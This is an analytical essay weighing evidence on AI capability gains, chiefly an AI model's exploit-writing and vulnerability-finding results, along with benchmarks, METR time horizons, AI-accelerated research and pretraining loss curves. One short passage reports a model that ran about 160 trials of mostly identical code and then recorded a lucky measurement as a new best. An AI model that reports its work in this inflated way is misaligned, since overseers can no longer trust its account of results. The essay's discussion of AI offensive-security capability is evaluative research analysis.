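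The public version of GPT-5.5 has safety filters, so the lack of a disaster after its release, which some sceptics also pointed to, is little evidence of what the model can do. When Wang and colleagues left OpenAI's filters on, the filters blocked GPT-5.5 before its first action in 88.2% of cases, and the model made no progress on an exploit in the rest.

By July, OpenAI had reported that its newer GPT-5.6 Sol was competitive with Mythos Preview on ExploitBench while writing about a third as many tokens. Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026) updated the Cyber-ECI and described both Mythos and GPT-5.6 Sol as very large leaps over the earlier trend, but gave no new estimate of their size in months. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) counted the April results of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 among the largest jumps in security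 ability AISI had seen since it began testing in 2023.

The gain in exploit writing was therefore real and large, and it came mostly from finishing exploits that earlier models could only start. Seven months ahead of trend is a reasonable estimate, but three months or a full year would also fit the evidence. It is less clear whether this was a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend, because three models from two companies are now well above the old trend line. AISI said in May that it could not yet tell which.

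### Finding vulnerabilities

Anthropic has a private test that comes close to measuring discovery under equal conditions. Models search open-source programs for flaws and try to exploit them, and the lowest level of success is causing a crash. According to Anthropic figures cited by Epoch AI, Mythos Preview caused a crash 76.7% of the time, compared with 61.5% for Opus 4.8 and 80% for the later Mythos 5. The gap between Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8 is clear, but much smaller than when the two models had to write exploits for Windows.

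The results from real software look far more dramatic. In Firefox 150 alone, Mozilla fixed 271 security bugs that Mythos Preview had identified. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) lists 180 of them as high-severity, 80 as moderate and 11 as low. Mozilla fixed a total of 423 security bugs in April, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025.

Mozilla rates a flaw high-severity if ordinary browsing could trigger it and its symptoms suggest that an exploit might be possible. Mozilla generally does not write exploits to check, so the rating does not mean that anyone has shown how to attack the browser. Most of these flaws would not be enough to compromise Firefox on their own.

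Mozilla credits its own methods as well as the model. In the months before it got access to Mythos Preview, its engineers built a system that assigned an AI model to each part of the code, had the model run tests to check suspected bugs, and removed duplicates. They developed it with Opus 4.6, which had already found what they called an impressive number of previously unknown flaws. Mozilla's monthly fixes rose to between 60 and 70 in February and March, before the jump in April. When Mythos Preview arrived, the engineers could put it straight into a working system. They say the new model improved every part of the process, but they do not say how many of the 271 bugs Opus 4.6 would have found in a search of the same size.

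The same question applies to the industry-wide figures. Epoch AI counted the serious flaws that 21 notable organisations, including Microsoft, Apple and the Linux project, added to the public register of vulnerabilities. The number was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. Epoch AI later counted about 1,550 high- and critical-severity flaws in June and 2,500 in July. The highest count for any month before the announcement was about 490.

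Such a rise could have happened without any improvement in the models. Project Glasswing gave organisations free credits to search for flaws, and OpenAI began a similar effort called Daybreak. Organisations that spend many times more on searching will find many more flaws with the same tools. Epoch AI accepts that greater interest may explain some of the rise, but considers it almost certain that easier discovery also contributed. The later months of the rise are especially hard to attribute to Mythos Preview because Mythos 5 and other strong models were also available by then.

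Companies that used the model were mostly enthusiastic. Mozilla compared it to an elite security researcher, and the security company Palo Alto Networks said that frontier models, including OpenAI's, had done a year's worth of testing in under three weeks. Epoch AI points out that these companies were Anthropic's partners and had received free credits. Their reports also don't show how much of the gain came from a better model and how much from a much bigger search.

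### Small models and the curl report

The case for a leap in discovery is weaker if older or smaller models can find the same flaws. AISLE, a startup that sells AI tools for finding vulnerabilities, set out to show that they can. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort gave eight small or inexpensive models the relevant code for flaws that Anthropic had used to demonstrate Mythos Preview. All eight spotted a 17-year-old flaw in the FreeBSD operating system. The smallest model uses 3.6 billion parameters at a time and costs $0.11 per million tokens.

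This task was much easier than Mythos Preview's. Fort had already picked out the faulty function and explained its role, so the models did not have to search a large codebase for it. Only one of the eight models fully explained a subtler flaw in OpenBSD, another operating system. Fort acknowledges that the tests do not show that small models could find and exploit the flaws unaided.

A reader then suggested trying the models on FreeBSD code in which the flaw had already been fixed. Fort ran each of six models on it three times. Only one correctly classified the code as safe every time, and three reported a flaw in every run. Reporting a flaw in both versions doesn't show that a model can tell dangerous code from safe code, so the perfect score on the first test is weaker evidence of that ability than it seems.

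AISLE's *System Over Model* answered the complaint about isolated code by having small models scan whole codebases. The models found the same FreeBSD flaw in repeated tests, along with new bugs that FreeBSD's developers confirmed. Fort, in *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE*, later counted three published FreeBSD vulnerabilities each for AISLE and Anthropic in the same release cycle. The counts are tiny and AISLE has a stake in the comparison, but the results show that other systems could still find flaws in code Anthropic had searched.

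clearbluejar's *System Over Model, Tested*, an independent attempt to repeat AISLE's work, ran AISLE's published scanner on about 50 FreeBSD files using two open-weight models. With the first model, the scanner marked 30 findings as valid. clearbluejar checked them all by hand and found only one real defect, which was not the flaw they were looking for. Further runs on the file containing that flaw found it 17 times out of 17. The small model could recognise the flaw, but a person would have had to sort through many false alarms to find it.

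The best-known sceptical result comes from curl, a program for transferring data that runs on billions of devices. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, wrote on his blog, daniel.haxx.se, that someone with access to Mythos Preview had scanned curl's code for the project. The report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After several hours of checking, curl's security team accepted one, of low severity. Of the other four, three were false positives and one was an ordinary bug. Stenberg concluded that the excitement about the model was "primarily marketing" and saw no evidence that it was much better than earlier tools.

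curl was an unusually hard place to look. Its developers had already used several AI tools, which had led to between 200 and 300 bug fixes in the previous eight to ten months. A model that searches after all those others can only find what they missed, so a short list does not show that it is a weak searcher. This was also one scan, run by someone outside the curl team, and a longer effort might have found more. Still, if Mythos Preview had been far better at discovery than everything before it, we would expect earlier tools to have left more for it to find.

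Mozilla said the model had not uncovered any entirely new classes of vulnerability, and Stenberg wrote that AI tools find more examples of the kinds of errors developers already know about.

### Fewer false alarms

The best reply to the sceptics is that finding flaws is only part of the work. Someone also has to check each report, decide how serious it is and write a fix. Mozilla's engineers recall that AI-generated reports used to be a burden because a plausible but wrong report takes almost no effort to produce and a lot of time to dismiss. If each report takes an hour to check, confirming one real flaw takes 30 hours of skilled work when 29 out of 30 reports are wrong, but two hours when half are wrong.

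Epoch AI argues that Mythos Preview's advantage in discovery comes mainly from its ability to write working exploits. A working exploit proves that a flaw is real, and can show that it is more serious than it looked. In the Windows test, Microsoft had rated exploitation as "unlikely" or "less likely" for 14 of the 21 flaws. Mythos Preview triggered 13 of those, and used one with the lowest rating to gain full control.

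The argument about false alarms rests on limited evidence. The cloud company Cloudflare also reported few of them. Stenberg wrote that the curl report had "barely any", but he was referring only to the roughly twenty ordinary bugs it described. Three of the five supposed vulnerabilities in the same report were false. Some of the reduction in false alarms also comes from the scaffold. Mozilla's system filtered out bad reports by requiring a test that reproduced the problem, including when it used Opus 4.6. When clearbluejar added one more checking step to AISLE's scanner, the 30 findings fell to five with the same model.

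Mythos Preview was therefore very good at finding vulnerabilities, but probably only moderately better than the models just before it on the same budget. It contributed more by confirming which flaws mattered, which depended on its skill at writing exploits.

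## How much did general capability rise at the same time?

Mythos Preview did better than Opus 4.6 on almost everything Anthropic measured outside security, but the gains varied a lot in size, and only some could fairly be called modest. They were large in programming and larger still in mathematics, although another company's model had already done nearly as well in mathematics. The increase in METR's time horizons was close to the existing trend, with a wide margin of error. The gains were smallest in work that depends on judgement.

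### Scores outside security

Anthropic published these scores in the system card, along with scores for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The last column uses the same log-odds scale as before, on which the Firefox result rose by 5.8.

| Benchmark | Task | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview | Better rival | Rise in log-odds over Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Fix reported faults in real programs | 80.8% | 93.9% | 80.6% | 1.3 |
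| SWE-bench Pro | Fix harder faults of the same kind | 53.4% | 77.8% | 57.7% | 1.1 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Complete jobs by typing commands | 65.4% | 82.0% | 75.1% | 0.9 |
| USAMO 2026 | Write proofs for olympiad problems | 42.3% | 97.6% | 95.2% | 4.0 |
| GraphWalks | Follow links through a very long text | 38.7% | 80.0% | 21.4% | 1.8 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, no tools | Answer expert questions in many fields | 40.0% | 56.8% | 44.4% | 0.7 |
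| GPQA Diamond | Answer graduate-level science questions | 91.3% | 94.5% | 94.3% | 0.5 |

Mythos Preview made large gains in programming. It left about a third as many SWE-bench Verified tasks unsolved as Opus 4.6 did, and about half as many on SWE-bench Pro. On a version of the test that includes screenshots and design drawings, it scored 59.0%, compared with 27.1% for Opus 4.6. SWE-bench takes its tasks from public code, so a model might have seen some of the answers in training. Anthropic looked for signs of memorised answers and concluded that memorisation did not explain the improvement.

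It is harder to say how much ability such a gain represents. If SWE-bench Pro separated models as sharply as ARC-AGI does, a rise of 1.1 in log-odds would require a gain of about 5 points on Epoch AI's index. If it separated them as gradually as WeirdML does, the same rise would require about 14 points. The range runs from a quarter to more than two-thirds of the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 on the index.

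The largest gain was in mathematics, where the score on the USAMO, the United States olympiad for secondary-school students, rose from 42.3% to 97.6%. The problems require full written proofs, which a panel of AI judges marked. (*Claude Opus 4.6*, a set of notes on the system card, lists Opus 4.6 as one of the judges.) Olympiad proofs have nothing to do with browsers or memory errors, so the rise is good evidence that Anthropic had improved more than the model's security skills.

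The rise in mathematics is weaker evidence of a jump for the field, because GPT-5.4 had already scored 95.2%. Most of the rise was Anthropic catching up with OpenAI. The same thing happened to a lesser degree on Terminal-Bench, where GPT-5.4 was already well ahead of Opus 4.6. On SWE-bench Pro, by contrast, no listed rival came within 20 points of Mythos Preview. R&D World's *Benchmark Snapshot* (2026) found that Mythos Preview led the best listed competitor in 17 of 18 comparisons, with a median lead of 13.1 points in those 17.

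GPQA Diamond was already nearly saturated, so the small gain on it is weak evidence either way. Humanity's Last Exam had plenty of room for improvement, and the gain on it was real but smaller than in programming. Epoch AI found a similar pattern when it examined whether AI progress had accelerated. It found acceleration on three measures, all weighted towards programming and mathematics, which suit reinforcement learning because a computer can check the answers. It found no acceleration on WeirdML, which had not been a focus of that training, though Epoch AI had only about a year of earlier data for comparison.

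Exploit writing also produces results that a computer can check. The benchmarks are therefore evidence of a general gain on work that a computer can check, but they are much less informative about everything else.

### METR's time horizons

METR tested an early checkpoint of Mythos Preview and put its 50% time horizon at 16 hours or more, with a 95% confidence interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. Only 5 of METR's 228 tasks were that long, so METR could not measure how far above 16 hours the horizon might be. On the same tasks, Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, and its interval of 5.3 to 66 hours contains the newer model's entire interval.

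The increase from 12 hours to 16 is close to the trend. The two announcements were 61 days apart, and at the 131-day doubling time from METR's January update, 12 hours would grow to about 16.6 in that time.

Opus 4.6 had been a bigger surprise than Mythos Preview. When Cotra made her forecast for 2026, the best measured horizon was Opus 4.5's 293 minutes, and the longer-run trend implied a little under 20 hours by the end of the year. If Opus 4.5 was on trend and the horizon doubled every 131 days, the best horizon should have been about 7 hours in early February and 10 in early April. Opus 4.6 was about three months ahead of that trend. At 16 hours, Mythos Preview would also have been about three months ahead, so it would have kept Opus 4.6's lead without adding to it.

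But 16 hours was a minimum, and at 30 hours Mythos Preview would have been about seven months ahead of the same line, matching Epoch AI's central estimate of its lead in security. METR's full interval runs from a month behind the line to almost eleven months ahead. The time horizon is therefore not positive evidence of a general jump, but it also doesn't show that the general gain was smaller than the security gain.

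In June 2026, METR ran Mythos 5, the next model after Mythos Preview, on 38 of its hardest software tasks. Mythos 5 generally did better than the early checkpoint of Mythos Preview and solved some tasks that no public model in METR's tests had solved. METR still could not find an upper limit to the model's ability, but it judged the results consistent with a "roughly on-trend" advance. Anthropic privately shared a little evidence that supported this judgment. The judgment is about the advance to Mythos 5 from a baseline that already included any gains from Mythos Preview.

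Hours may also be a misleading unit. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed METR's 228 tasks without assuming that every tenfold increase in human time makes a task harder by the same amount. For AI models, tasks that take people two minutes were nearly as hard as tasks that take them thirty. Outside that range, difficulty rose fairly steadily with the logarithm of the time. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Some earlier models made the easier gain, but Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview were both already well past that range.

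By November 2026, METR had built harder tasks. Kinniment and colleagues reported that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months and that the best public models reached 27 hours on the new tasks with checkable answers. That is roughly tenfold growth in a year, compared with sevenfold at METR's January rate. Compared with this faster trend, Mythos Preview looks less exceptional than it did in April.

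### Is success half the time enough?

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of claims about AI progress, objects that a 50% success rate is too low because people cannot rely on a system that fails as often as it succeeds. METR also publishes an 80% horizon, the task length at which a model should succeed four times out of five. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* calls the 80% horizon more useful for deciding how much work to give a model without review.

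Opus 4.6 had an 80% horizon of about 1 hour 10 minutes, a tenth of its 50% horizon. Both numbers come from one fitted curve, which we can extend to higher success rates. At 98%, the horizon would be about one minute.

That last number is not a serious estimate of what Opus 4.6 can do dependably, because a few faulty tasks or odd failures would completely change the result at that end of the curve. METR gives this as one reason for not publishing a 99% horizon, and adds that it would need many more tasks, most of them very short. Still, the calculation shows that a 12-hour horizon is little assurance to someone who needs the work to be right.

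Marcus's objection is a strong reason not to read 16 hours as two days of dependable labour, but a weaker reason to doubt the growth. METR finds very similar trends at 50% and 80% success rates, and expects the same at higher rates. If so, a stricter standard shortens every model's horizon but doesn't make the proportional increase from one model to the next much smaller.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares METR-style horizons with figures that OpenAI and Google released about using AI for their own work. For models of matching ability and at 80% success, the METR-style estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than an extrapolation of METR's chart would suggest.

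Some gap is unsurprising, because METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and results that a program can score, while work inside a company usually depends on knowledge of the project and of what colleagues want. METR has found that models do substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when a program checks it. The slower growth is harder to dismiss. If it continues, even a real jump on METR's tasks may mean a smaller one in the work people want done.

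### Research and judgement

AI research is a useful test because a computer can score some of the work but not all of it. The results on two of Anthropic's AI research tasks don't look like the Firefox result. In the first task, a model tries to speed up a program that trains language models. The average speed-up was 16.5 times for Opus 4.5, 34 times for Opus 4.6 and 52 times for Mythos Preview, so the proportional gain from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview was smaller than the gain between the two Opus models. In the second, which involves training a simulated four-legged robot, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 scored about the same (19.5 and 21.0), and Mythos Preview scored 30.9.

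An outside group gave an early version of Mythos Preview an unpublished machine-learning problem with five key insights to rediscover. It found four, while Opus 4.6 found two. The testers estimated that an experienced engineer would need several days to a week to reach, test and implement those four. They called the model a significant step up in practical usefulness, but it judged its own ideas poorly, tested its hypotheses too little and drew overconfident conclusions. They also thought the problem was unusually well suited to AI because it was well defined and gave quick feedback.

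Anthropic's staff saw similar weaknesses in daily use. In one case, a model asked to speed up some code stopped finding improvements, then ran about 160 more trials, mostly of identical code, and recorded a lucky measurement as a new best. Of 18 staff who answered a survey, one thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer. Four more gave it a 50% chance of being able to after three months of work on its scaffold.

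A better model can still make the people who use it much faster. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot experiment that randomly assigned people to work with either Opus 4.6 or Fable 5, the general-use version of Mythos 5. Each participant had eight hours to reduce the running time of a program that gives a model further training. Those with Fable 5 matched the other group's eight-hour result after about 4.4 hours, so they were about 1.8 times as fast. This is a substantial gain between models released within four months of each other, though again on a task where success is measured by running time.

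METR's November results include tasks that are not measured by time. Models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, told MIT Technology Review that this did not surprise him. The models were released months after Mythos Preview, so it is very unlikely that Mythos Preview could do these tasks well in April.

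Kinniment and colleagues found that models were improving on tasks that are hard to score. "Modest" is therefore about right for the progress in judgement, which was much smaller than the progress in programming.

### Has Anthropic's progress sped up?

A capability index should be the best way to weigh all these results together. Anthropic's index, the AECI, combines public scores with hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal to the company. It is also the most disputed measure of Mythos Preview.

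In April, Anthropic fitted one straight line to the scores of its successive best models before a chosen break, and another to the scores after it. With the break at each of the three previous models in turn, the later line was between 1.86 and 4.3 times as steep as the earlier one.

The range is wide because few models set the record. With the latest breakpoint, the second line joins only two models, so the slope depends almost entirely on Mythos Preview's score. That score was also uncertain because most of the benchmarks were too easy for the model. Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview appeared to be above the earlier trend, with large error bars, and that it could not tell whether the faster pace would last.

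The company attributed the gain to human research. It had interviewed the people responsible, who said the AI models available at the time had not helped them significantly. It could not publish the details because it considered them commercially sensitive.

METR reached a different view of the period that followed, after Anthropic gave it access to internal data and staff to study how far AI was speeding up the company's research. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's estimate that Anthropic's capabilities had advanced about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3. METR thought AI's own contribution to research probably accounted for most of the change.

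METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers. METR was free to state its main conclusions about risk and to describe in general terms what was missing. It added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. The AECI scores are in the published report, so readers can debate the pace of improvement, but they can't check most of the evidence for its cause.

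The April and November accounts can both be true. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) reads METR as saying that several things may have started the acceleration, and that AI is now the main reason it continues. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the study and did not see the redacted material. On this reading, people built Mythos Preview largely without AI help, and the model then helped them build what came next.

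Whether AI could really double the pace depends on how much faster it makes researchers. Cotra works it out in three steps:

- Capability depends on the computing used in training multiplied by the efficiency of the methods. If computing keeps growing at its old rate, efficiency has to improve about two to three times as fast for overall progress to double.
- Finding better methods takes both labour and computing for experiments. If the two matter equally, output grows with the square root of labour, so a two- to threefold speed-up needs four to nine times as much labour.
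- Good ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which pushes the requirement up to perhaps ten times.

Anthropic's staff informally put their own speed-up at about 12 times in late 2026, which on Cotra's figures would be enough to double overall progress. In April, when staff reported a speed-up of about four times, Anthropic calculated that doubling overall progress would take roughly ten times that. By that estimate, a speed-up of 12 times is still far too small.

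Self-reports are weak evidence for either conclusion. In May 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's February report on automated research and found that the report's staff survey provided little evidence about the level of risk, partly because people struggle to answer such questions accurately.

The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist offers a simpler explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread of short posts begun in 2024. Frontier progress roughly doubled in speed in the second half of 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared (models trained with reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering). That acceleration came from OpenAI's models. The pace of Anthropic's models also roughly doubled, but not until late 2025. Nobody credited AI research assistants for OpenAI's acceleration, because they were not good enough in 2024. The blogger suggests that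 Anthropic's acceleration may have the same cause as OpenAI's, with large-scale reinforcement learning arriving later.

Anyone can check the pattern behind this explanation in Epoch AI's public index. The explanation would also account for why programming and mathematics improved so much more than judgement. But it doesn't rule out METR's explanation, since a similar change in slope can have different causes, and METR saw evidence about those causes that nostalgebraist could not. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, allows for both explanations. He accepts that AI labour has contributed a great deal, but thinks some of the faster progress came from reinforcement learning making advances easier to achieve for the same effort.

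OpenAI's internal data give another reason for caution. Grendel1209 (2026) points out in *Grendel1209's Shortform* that OpenAI's researchers used about ten times as many tokens in November as in July, while the number of experiments per researcher had almost levelled off. If AI had doubled the pace at Anthropic, we would expect a comparable speedup at a company of the same kind with similar models. The comparison is suggestive at best, because researchers can make faster progress by running better experiments, not just more.

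This evidence doesn't settle whether Mythos Preview was a one-time jump or came early in a period of faster improvement. Mowshowitz notes that, from public models alone, one could argue that capability jumped once at Mythos and improved at the same pace before and after. METR's chart also includes unreleased internal models, whose scores kept rising too quickly to fit that explanation.

dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew the chart to allow for both. A jump at Mythos Preview followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before fits the scores well. If the steeper slope begins ten weeks after the early version of Mythos Preview, to allow time for the model to affect research, the figure is 1.69. dprkay also notes that the error bars are big enough for some of the pattern to be noise. A line with both a jump and a bend has more freedom than a line with only a bend, so it will always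 fit at least as well, and the good fit is not strong evidence that there was a jump.

Still, dprkay's reading of the index is probably the most reasonable one. An unusually large step in capability explains Mythos Preview's lead over Opus 4.6 on difficult programming tests, and over the later Opus 4.7 on exploits, better than steady improvement does. If so, "modest" understates the general gain on Anthropic's own index, though METR's time horizons can't confirm a jump.

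The next few models should help show why progress sped up. If large-scale reinforcement learning gave a one-off boost, Anthropic's progress should continue at about its new speed, as OpenAI's did after 2024. If AI research assistance is the main cause, each better model should speed up work on the next, and progress should keep accelerating. dprkay suspects that this acceleration has begun. By dprkay's estimate, which is based on a handful of models, progress ran at about 1.5 times the old rate for much of 2026 and only recently reached twice the old rate.

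## Did a larger model cause the gain?

Training figures that OpenAI and Anthropic published in November and December 2026 suggest that Mythos Preview's size contributed to the gain but was probably not the main cause. The model was probably larger than any Anthropic had released before, but developers rarely change only a model's size. A new model usually also gets more computing in training, better methods, different data and more reinforcement learning. The figures, which both companies had previously kept secret, make these causes easier to tell apart.

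### What scaling laws predict

People who expect larger models to be better usually point to scaling laws. These formulas relate a model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, to the resources used to train it. *Scaling Laws, Carefully* (Weng, 2026) describes how loss falls along a predictable curve, a power law, as developers increase parameters, training data and compute.

A model's loss on a text is the average negative natural logarithm of the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came next (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*). A model that gave every correct token a probability of 50% would have a loss of 0.69, and at 90% the loss would be 0.11. Pretraining loss, which OpenAI reports as log-perplexity, is a model's loss on unseen text after pretraining and before any later training.

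The best-known scaling law comes from researchers at DeepMind, who fitted it in 2022 while developing a model called Chinchilla:

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

L is the loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training data. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, because text is not perfectly predictable. The second term is the extra loss from having too few parameters, and the third is the extra loss from having too little data. By training many models of different sizes, the researchers estimated that E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

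The table shows the formula's results for four models, each with 20 training tokens per parameter. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter per token.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Operations | Predicted loss | Fall from previous row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 20 billion | 1.2 × 10²⁰ | 2.58 | |
| 10 billion | 200 billion | 1.2 × 10²² | 2.13 | 0.45 |
| 100 billion | 2 trillion | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 1.91 | 0.22 |
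| 1 trillion | 20 trillion | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | 1.80 | 0.11 |

Each row takes 100 times as much computing as the one above it, but the loss falls by only half as much as it did the time before. (Later researchers revised the constants, so the pattern matters more here than the exact losses.)

Adding parameters alone is a poor use of computing. If a developer made the 100-billion-parameter model ten times larger without adding data, the loss would fall by about 0.04. Using the same amount of computing for roughly three times the parameters and three times the data would lower the loss by about 0.06.

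The formula also assumes that methods and data quality stay the same. A better design or cleaner data can lower the loss with the same number of parameters and tokens. The formula predicts only loss, so it cannot be used to predict at what point a model will learn to write exploits.

### OpenAI's loss figures

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that developers should use loss to track progress and to set shared safety standards. He published the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5. In his view, the many techniques in a modern model mostly harness an intelligence that comes from learning to predict a very large body of data.

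overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives the main figures. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70.

Those differences look small for a single token, but they multiply over a long passage. The typical probability given to the correct token rises from 37% to 40% and then to 47%. With a loss 0.15 lower, a model gives the correct version of a 100-token passage a probability about three million times as high.

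Predicting which abilities a model will have at a given loss is much harder. Mowshowitz's post *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), on his blog Don't Worry About the Vase, quotes the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear where on the scale. The link between 0.76 and mathematics was observed afterwards, on one company's models.

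The same figures are a strong argument against treating lower loss as the main source of progress. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI's loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. In that time, OpenAI's models went from answering fairly simple questions to completing long programming tasks. The 2024 acceleration in Epoch AI's capability index came in the middle of this period. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* notes that the acceleration roughly coincided with a greater focus on reinforcement learning.

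Security skills improved in a similar way. According to Mowshowitz, GPT-5.5 had about the same loss as GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025. At that time, no model could complete AISI's expert-level security challenges. By April 2026, GPT-5.5 was not far behind Mythos Preview on ExploitGym. OpenAI therefore achieved most of a Mythos-sized gain in security without lowering its models' loss much. This shows that a gain of this kind need not come from better pretraining, though it doesn't show how Anthropic achieved its own.

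### Why did the loss start falling faster?

OpenAI's loss began to fall faster in early 2026. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fitted two straight lines to the figures for METR. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. At the old rate, the fall from o3's 0.902 to GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.761 would have taken more than six years.

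The factor of seven is uncertain. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on both companies' disclosures, gives METR's range as about 4 to 10 times. OpenAI published figures for only 13 models, all measured on text from its own codebase. Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI admits the test set is small and that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the curve's shape is partly an artefact of the measurement.

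The tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens, may also be a problem, because OpenAI changed it between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If a new tokenizer makes longer tokens, each one is harder to predict, so the average loss per token can rise even when the model has improved. Some people worry that OpenAI did not correct for this. If so, the flat stretch would look flatter than it was, and the later fall more abrupt.

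The biggest caveat is that capability did not speed up by anything like seven times. 机器之心 reports that METR found no matching acceleration in the ECI. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) summarises an explanation METR later proposed, that models differ in how well they use extra output tokens, so their scores can depend on how much they write as well as on how well they predict text. METR presented this as a hypothesis, in a note that had received less review than its usual reports.

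In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026), a user of the discussion site LessWrong, offers a less dramatic explanation for the fall itself, arguing that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then fixed the problem. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had described a model from about March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, the company applied two years of ordinary improvements and its unused computing power within a few months. gw does not claim to know this is true, but thinks it should be the default explanation until someone shows a better one.

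That seems right to me as a starting assumption, because it explains both the long flat stretch and the sudden fall. If so, we can't use the steep part of OpenAI's curve to measure what size alone contributes, because larger training runs and better methods would have arrived together.

### What loss leaves out

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, answered Pachocki on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) and published the company's own loss curve. He agreed that loss is an excellent research tool, but pointed out that it doesn't account for reinforcement learning, which happens after pretraining. The table gives examples from 机器之心's report, with scores on Anthropic's capability index, the AECI.

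| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

Each company measures loss on its own code, so Anthropic's lower losses do not mean that its models predict better. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) reports that only the slopes of the two curves are comparable.

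The three Sonnet models gained more than 10 points in eight months with no visible change in loss. GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but their scores differ by 22 points. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of that gap to reinforcement learning.

GPT-4.5 is the closest thing to a public test of model size. OpenAI made it larger than its predecessors but did not train it as a reasoning model. On Epoch AI's index, it scored 10 points more than GPT-4o, which is half the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. That is substantial, but o3 improved on GPT-4o by more than twice as much without a meaningfully lower loss. OpenAI surely changed more than the size of GPT-4.5, and o3 may have had other improvements besides its reinforcement learning, so the comparison doesn't fully separate the effects of the two.

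Pretraining still matters. Raschka describes it as giving a model knowledge that later training helps it use. Reinforcement learning also needs successful attempts to reinforce. If a model solves a task once in ten attempts, there are plenty, but if it succeeds once in a million, there are almost none. A better pretrained model can therefore improve more from the same reinforcement learning. In that case the gains from pretraining and reinforcement learning multiply, so there is no single correct way to divide the credit between them.

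### Where Mythos Preview falls on the curve

According to 机器之心, Mythos Preview had a pretraining loss of 0.250. Claude 1 had 0.313 in March 2023, Claude 3 Opus had 0.295 in February 2024, and the three Sonnet models stayed at 0.279 until February 2025.

The loss fell by about 0.027 a year from Claude 1 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and by about 0.025 a year from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Mythos Preview. On these figures, Mythos Preview was roughly in line with Anthropic's earlier progress in pretraining. The loss then fell faster, by about 0.043 a year between April and November 2026, when the company's best internal model reached 0.225.

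However, an average over 14 months can hide a sudden step. 机器之心 gives no loss for Opus 4.6, the model that matters most for the comparison. It reports that Anthropic's loss fell by roughly 0.012 between mid-2024 and mid-2025, which would put the loss near 0.267 by mid-2025. If Opus 4.6 was no worse than that, the loss fell by at most about 0.017 between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. The improvement from that one release could therefore be anywhere from very little to most of a year's progress.

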